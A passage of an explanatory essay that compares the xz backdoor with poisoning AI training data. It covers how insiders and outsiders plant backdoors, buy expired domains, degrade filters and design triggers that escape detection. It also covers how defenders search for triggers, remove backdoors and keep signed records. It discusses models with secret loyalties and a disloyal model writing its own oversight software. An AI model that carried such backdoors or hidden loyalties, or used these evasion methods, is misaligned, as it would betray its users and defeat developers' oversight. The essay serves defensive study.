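An insider who can bypass a data filter needs far fewer poisoned documents than an outsider. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, and they assume that 250 are enough to create a backdoor. An outsider would have to get 250,000 documents into the unfiltered data for 250 to get through. An insider who can add files after the filter has run needs only the 250. If the 5-trillion-parameter model they consider takes more than 250, both attackers need more, but the outsider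 still needs a thousand times as many as the insider.

An insider can also attack the filter. Banerjee and Aarne describe replacing it with a less accurate one or corrupting its training data. If an insider reduced the filter's catch rate from 99.9% to 99%, an outside accomplice would need only 25,000 poisoned documents. The insider would never handle any of them, and the change might look like an ordinary loss of quality.

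Banerjee and Aarne think the severe legal consequences somewhat deter insiders. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. As far as they know, no court has tested whether that law covers employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

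Punishment also depends on finding out who did it. Whoever used the name Jia Tan has so far lost only that pseudonym. An AI company can't punish a poisoner unless it finds the poisoned documents and has a record of who added them.

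## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison between xz and a poisoned corpus extends beyond trust, a hiding place and an automated process, because an attack and the response to it involve more steps. The table covers nine of these steps, and its last column shows whether the attacker or the defender benefits where a poisoned corpus differs from xz.

| Step | Does xz carry over? | Who benefits from the difference |
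|---|---|---|
| Gaining trust | Only for insiders | Attackers, because outsiders can also get text into a corpus |
| A place to hide | Yes, for another reason | Neither side clearly |
| Activation | No | Attackers, because training reads all its data |
| Rehearsal | No | Defenders, because an attacker can't be sure the poison will work |
| Exclusive use | Mostly not | Defenders, because other people can set off a trigger |
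| Outside scrutiny | No | Attackers, because few outsiders see the data |
| Proof | No | Attackers, because a suspicious response may have an innocent cause |
| Removal | No | Attackers, because going back may mean training again |
| Attribution | Partly | Defenders, if the developer keeps good records |

### Trust and hiding places

Jia Tan worked on xz for more than a year to get the right to publish its releases, but someone who wants to change a training corpus can sometimes do it by buying expired web domains. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other US and allied agencies, explains that some large image datasets are only lists of links, and that some of the linked domains have expired. Anyone who buys one of those domains can change what the link leads to. Buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset,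 COYO-700M, it could cost as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can also edit pages just before a copy and hope that nobody corrects them in time. The guidance cites an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

An attacker therefore needs trust only to gain an insider's advantages. The expired-domain attack still resembles xz in that people who train on the list may download a different picture from the one its compilers saw, just as packagers who built xz from the tarball got different files from those that readers saw in the repository.

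The comparison holds better for how the malicious material is hidden. The xz backdoor was hidden in test files that people couldn't read, and most training documents go unread because there are too many of them. According to the guidance, a web crawl has no trusted curators who might notice a malicious edit. Defenders can use programs to search the text, which helps unless the harm lies in a pattern that no single document contains.

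### Activation

Jia Tan's payload needed a build script to extract it, which gave defenders a second place to look. Pappas and Gazzillo's checker caught the attack there, because a compiler doesn't need to open test files. No similar rule can protect a training run, because its purpose is to read the data.

A backdoor with a trigger does need a second part, because somebody has to show the trigger to the finished model. The xz attacker likewise had to log in with the right certificate. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines an insider who puts a password into a company's code or the model's system prompt. Copies of the model that receive the password then pass it on to others. A developer who monitors prompts has some chance of noticing this.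 But Forethought is also concerned about a secret loyalty that works without a password, which would have no second part to find.

### Rehearsal

Jia Tan could test the backdoor privately, and a build that worked once would work again under the same conditions. The testing evidently missed some configurations, though, such as those that later caused the Valgrind errors.

Training is much less predictable. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One backdoor made a safety classifier label harmful messages as safe. Its strongest version worked on 100% of triggered prompts in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 15% in the 8-billion one and 96% in the 70-billion one. Another backdoor, which made answers strongly negative in tone, worked on 83%, 71% and 8%, respectively. An attacker who tested either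 backdoor on the small Llama would have misjudged how well it worked on one of the larger models.

An insider can get round some of this. Developers already train small models to compare versions of their data, so an insider's documents might be tested several times without the insider having to run the tests. Forethought also worries about an attacker who has access to the model partway through training and uses it to design innocent-looking data for that model. It suggests that developers treat data generated midway through a run with extra caution and add it only after checking where it came from.

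### Exclusive use

Only the holder of a private key could use the xz backdoor. A backdoor that a model learns from poisoned documents is much less protected against use by others, because anyone who sees its trigger can type it.

People may also set off the backdoor without seeing the trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe". "Joe Biden" then worked as a trigger although it had never appeared in training. So did phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which switched off an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals on up to 97% of prompts. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in several kinds of attack, words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful answers.

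An attacker can reduce this risk by requiring several triggers at once, which according to *Lethe* (2025) makes a backdoor much less likely to go off by accident. Banerjee and Aarne describe a coding model that misbehaves only when it sees both signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company, which the developer's own tests would probably never combine. But the triggers still appear in plain text in the prompts, like a password, and the developer may log those prompts. A defender who finds the triggers there can use them to reproduce the behaviour, which Freund and the other analysts could never do with the xz backdoor.

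A stranger who triggers a secret loyalty in a model gains nothing from it, because the loyalty benefits the same person no matter who is using the model.

### What outsiders can inspect

Freund could download xz, rebuild it and measure how it ran without anyone's permission. An outsider who suspects a commercial model can usually only ask it questions, which exposed little in Lamerton and Roger's audits. Outsiders can still notice open favouritism. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The model did this in ordinary use, where a careful attacker would keep such behaviour hidden.

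Companies that publish a model's weights let outsiders examine the model more closely, but most of them don't publish the training data, so customers depend on the developer's word. The NSA guidance advises customers to require a formal certificate that the data contained no known compromised material, but such a certificate covers only poison the developer knows about.

The xz backdoor had a side effect that Freund could measure, and a backdoored model may have one too. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, planting a backdoor barely changed most benchmark scores, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points compared with the same model fine-tuned without poison. A user without the clean version couldn't make this comparison, and an attacker may be able to reduce such traces. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide their backdoors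 by penalising any change in how a model handled ordinary prompts. This training ruined the 8-billion-parameter model, but in the others the negative-tone backdoor still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts on average. The backdoor that switched off refusals mostly failed. This kind of concealment requires control over the training procedure, so a person who only plants web pages can't use it.

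### Searching a finished model for a trigger

The most direct way to search for a trigger is to try many candidates and see which ones change the model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from each model's vocabulary, added the real trigger, and inserted every candidate into about 150 test prompts. The real trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 cases and was among the top three in 17, but in one case it ranked only 345th. They conclude that this method recovers a trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That is too generous, because a real defender would not know whether the candidates included the trigger or where in the prompt the attacker had put it.

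Still, a defender can feasibly search for a single-token trigger. These models have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens or more, so testing every token would take several times as many prompts as Hughes and colleagues used. The same search is not feasible for longer triggers. The 24,000 tokens they tested make 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each pair on 150 prompts would take 86 billion prompts. Most published experiments use triggers of two tokens or more, and when the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, there is no list of candidates to try.

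Hughes and colleagues also tried three methods that start with an arbitrary string and adjust it step by step until the model misbehaves. None found the planted trigger, but they found other strings that got past the model's guardrails. Such strings exist for most models, whether or not anyone has tampered with them.

To separate planted triggers from these ordinary weaknesses, they looked inside the model. They chose a number, B, that measures how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to a prompt, and then calculated σ₁, roughly how much the prompt's wording can change the influence of the weights on B. This value is large for a prompt that the model refuses. A planted trigger seems to steer the model around its refusal mechanism, so σ₁ drops. For a candidate *c*, they compute

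ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*)

The filter kept only candidates that changed the model's behaviour on at least 30% of prompts and had a ρ of 0.8 or less. This removed most false leads and kept nearly all the real triggers. It would not have ruled out the phrases about Trump and Obama, which also lowered σ₁, but a defender who found those would already be very close to the right answer.

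Another approach uses the fact that language models can sometimes repeat parts of their training data, which may include poisoned documents. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner extracts this memorised text, looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers. Matsuoka calls it a significant result because the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. In a test on six models with backdoors that produced insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. It works mainly on fixed phrases, and Matsuoka warns that it may miss a trigger that depends on context.

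*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model that misbehaves when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without any prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and even it would not have triggered the backdoor. It ranked second on the paper's own measure, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator could have followed it up, but only by recognising a harmless question about a children's book as a clue.

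A defender may not need to find the trigger. Matsuoka describes simple detectors that used a deliberately backdoored model's internal activity to predict when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%, even without being trained on the trigger. The results come from a few models whose backdoors the researchers knew about, and an attacker who knows about the detector could train the backdoor to avoid it.

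In IARPA's programme, Reese and colleagues found that looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. Working backwards to find a backdoor's trigger was probably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. But they judge that today's language models have so many possible inputs that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

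### Proof

Once analysts had extracted the compiled payload from the xz samples, nobody could offer an innocent explanation for it. A model contains no comparable payload to extract. If a strange word switches off a model's refusals, this shows that somebody can elicit the behaviour, but, as Hughes and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that anyone planted it. On one of their classifiers, 97% of randomly chosen tokens made the model call a harmful message safe, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative.

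Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" for accidental weaknesses of this kind. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker can exploit this as if someone had planted it. They think this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. An insider whose backdoor was discovered could presumably claim that it had arisen by accident.

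Comparing a suspect model with a clean one helps. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison showed no outlier comparable to the trigger. But a defender can train such a model only after separating the clean data from the poisoned data.

The strongest proof would be the poisoned documents themselves. A developer who has found a fixed trigger phrase and kept all the training data can search the text for it. Finding 250 documents with the same random string followed by nonsense would be about as convincing as finding the xz payload. Without the data, an investigator would have to argue from the model's behaviour alone. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors may struggle to rule out foul play even by repeating the training run, because training doesn't give exactly the same result twice.

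### Removing a backdoor

Debian users removed the xz backdoor by installing an older version. An AI company can also go back to an older model, but it loses everything the newer one learned, and the older model may have trained on the same poisoned web pages. Debian could use the dates of Jia Tan's commits to choose a safe version, while a developer without a record of its training data can't tell when the poison arrived. Customers can partly protect themselves in advance. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work.

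The alternative is to repair the model. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods their programme explored reduced the threat, but defenders could never be certain that a model was clean. Later results suggest why removal is difficult and offer some hope.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted triggers during pretraining that make the models switch language. It identified the ten attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that responded most to the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing a language in normal use. The reported overlap scores imply that three to six heads, depending on the model, were in both groups. Because the backdoor relied on ordinary language machinery, a defender who removes it risks damaging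 something useful. In an experiment with similar triggers, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control what the model did next. Disabling features elsewhere in the model did suppress the behaviour.

Cruder ways of removing parts of a model have had mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues removed half the attention heads from their models, the success rate of the backdoor that switches off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. The negative-tone backdoor was even harder to remove. It worked more often after they removed 90% of a model, even though the model's general knowledge dropped to the level of guessing.

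Removing a backdoor that the defender knows about can also suppress others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in small open models, each triggered by three unusual words. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the other seven. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the backdoor that made the model answer in German also suppressed the one for French, as did removing either of the ones that changed the text to capitals or lower case. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors.

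If this works generally, a developer could weaken an attacker's backdoors by planting a few others and removing them. Forethought had suggested trying this a few months earlier, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method. But two of the eight backdoors, which made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", survived the removal of nearly all the others. All eight triggers also had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues had planted most of them in the same short round of training. A real attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the defender's. The best evidence that the effect reaches further comes from the Gaperon models, where removal also carried over between the language triggers from pretraining and backdoors that Bouger and colleagues added later.

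Researchers are still testing new ways to remove backdoors. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the model's weights directly, and Matsuoka reports that a form of adversarial training on a model's internal activity improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The NEEDLE experiments, like most others, use models with a few billion parameters and backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A defender who removes one backdoor also can't assume it was the only one. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several can exist in the same model without weakening each other.

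### Finding the culprit

The xz project's maintainers had an excellent record of Jia Tan's actions but didn't know who was behind the name. An AI company, by contrast, usually knows its employees' names, addresses and bank details, but if it doesn't log changes to its data, it can't tell which of them added a file.

Attribution is much easier for a company than for an open-source project, so it is one of the few steps where a well-run developer could do better. The NSA guidance recommends that whoever changes a dataset should sign the change cryptographically. A thief could use somebody else's signing key, but investigators would still have a real person to interview. For text from the web, the developer can record the address and the date of collection, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, but these may lead only to a false name.

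### Signed lists of the data

A data manifest is a signed list of every file in the approved dataset, with each file's fingerprint, and is meant to ensure that the model trains on those same files. Under the NSA guidance, a company would keep its data in a signed database that only accepts additions, so a correction would be a new entry and the old one would stay visible. A training run would check the database's certificate when it opens the data, and if the check failed, the company would stop the run and audit the whole database. An insider could then not add 250 files to storage after filtering without leaving a record.

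Fingerprints would also stop the expired-domain attack if the people who compile a list of links recorded one for each picture. Whoever downloads the pictures could then discard any that had changed. This would also discard some good data, because many websites change their pictures for harmless reasons.

A manifest only shows that the data hasn't changed since somebody signed it. If the web text already contained poison, the manifest would include it. The guidance states that web crawls have no original version to compare with, and calls filtering malicious data at that scale a "best-effort endeavor". It suggests trusting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. It also advises organisations that can't check the data properly not to use web crawls until some system for establishing trust exists. Following this advice strictly would rule out pretraining for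 many small developers.

Aborting a run is also expensive because it leaves thousands of processors idle. If an engineer can stop a run by fixing a typo without signing the change, engineers will want a way to override the check, which an insider could also use.

### A second approver

A rule requiring two approvals would protect training data better than it would have protected xz. It would have done little for xz, because whoever controlled Jia Tan could have invented the second approver. That is much harder in a company that interviews and pays its staff. An insider there would have to recruit a real colleague, who might report them.

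The approver can't read billions of documents but can check the decisions people make, such as which sources to include, how to weight them and what the filters remove. The approver can also ask why somebody added 250 files to a dataset that had already been filtered. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise dataset changes and new model releases, with a log of who approved what.

They acknowledge that measures like these significantly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. A researcher who tries several data mixtures a day won't want to wait for a signature each time, and a tired approver may sign without checking the data. A company could require approval only for data that goes into a model it intends to release, since most experiments never lead to a release.

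### Records of everything the model saw

A complete, tamper-proof record of the training data would make up for several disadvantages that AI developers have compared with the developers who dealt with the xz backdoor, though it would not prevent poisoning. Investigators could search the record for a trigger, find who added the documents containing it, and identify the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on them. The developer might then have to repeat only the training after that checkpoint.

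Storing the training text would be easy for a company that can afford the 5-trillion-parameter model that Banerjee and Aarne consider. The model would train on 100 trillion tokens, which would fill about 400 terabytes at roughly 4 bytes per token. They also want developers to record the state of the model at each step of training, which would take far more space. With 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights takes 10 terabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce about a million terabytes. They expect major storage bottlenecks and call for research into a more efficient method. Saving the exact order of the data and an occasional checkpoint would take far less storage and would probably let an investigator answer most of their questions.

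A permanent archive also contains personal information and copyrighted text, which the developer may have to delete on request, and it would be valuable to thieves. The NSA guidance prefers databases that only allow additions, but it accepts that companies sometimes need to delete old material. As a compromise, the developer could keep a deleted document's fingerprint and history, though nobody could search its text any more.

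### Secrecy about the filters

Anyone could read xz's code and its automated tests. This helped Freund, but also Jia Tan, who knew which checks the backdoor had to get past. An insider at an AI company who knows how the data filters work can keep rewriting a poisoned document until it passes. Forethought therefore suggests that companies restrict knowledge of their filters and audits if experiments show that attackers gain a lot from practicing against them. Banerjee and Aarne would divide the work, so that one team filters spam, another looks for hidden messages, and few people know the whole system.

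They acknowledge the drawbacks. Teams that can't talk to each other work less efficiently and may build worse filters, and the few people who understand the whole system gain a lot of power. Secrecy also makes outside scrutiny even harder. The FineWeb2 team published its filters so that others could check and reuse them, and keeping them secret would mean giving up the main benefit of an open corpus. A private company loses less, because outsiders can't see its filters anyway. It could still let a few outside auditors examine them under a confidentiality agreement, though a few more people would then know how the filters work.

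### Advice that has dated

The 2025 guidance advises developers to add clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, provided there are only a few. That advice looks weaker now, because five months later the experiment by Souly and colleagues showed that a much larger clean corpus gave almost no protection.

The guidance also explains how to distinguish an attack from data drift, in which the world gradually changes from what a model learned. It treats a slow change in performance as a sign of drift and a sudden change as more likely to be caused by an attacker. That may be true for sabotage, but the operators of a backdoored model would see neither kind of change before the trigger appeared. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, which may explain why it covers visible failures more than hidden behaviour.

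### Forethought's three plans

Forethought sorts these safeguards into three plans by how much a company does. It uses the plans to decide which research would be most useful, and roughly estimates how to divide additional effort among them.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model or its prompt | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
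| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested share of extra research | About 40% | About 55% | About 5% |

Forethought suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were still at Plan C. If so, an insider has no need to poison a corpus, because it would probably be easier to privately fine-tune a disloyal copy of the model and swap it for the real one. A company can prevent this by comparing fingerprints of the weights, which is well-understood security work and needs no new AI research. Defending the corpus makes sense only after the company has done this.

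Under Plan B, the company has to find or neutralise a backdoor without knowing what the model trained on. Forethought proposes giving the defenders other advantages, such as a lot of computing power and the chance to train the model further after the attacker has finished. It also suggests planting a "master password" that overrides all others and including it whenever the model is in use, though nobody has shown that this would override an attacker's password. The company could also accept that the model may be compromised and limit what it can do, much as running liblzma in a separate process would have protected the SSH server. Forethought expects Plan B to fail eventually and would use it only while a company builds the records for Plan A.

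Forethought was more confident about audits than later evidence justifies. It wrote in its note that auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time by questioning them. In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing in models with a narrow loyalty until they knew whom it favoured. Forethought may have had broader loyalties in mind, which would show up in more conversations. But every plan includes audits, and Plan C relies only on them.

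Plan A has a gap too, because a record of poisoned data is useful only to someone who can recognise the poison, and Forethought would still have researchers test the company's filters and audits by attacking them. It still thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI systems will by then be able to help build the record-keeping. That is plausible if the companies start with a clean model. But an already disloyal model writing the record-keeping software would be in much the same position as Jia Tan was when Collin handed over the releases.
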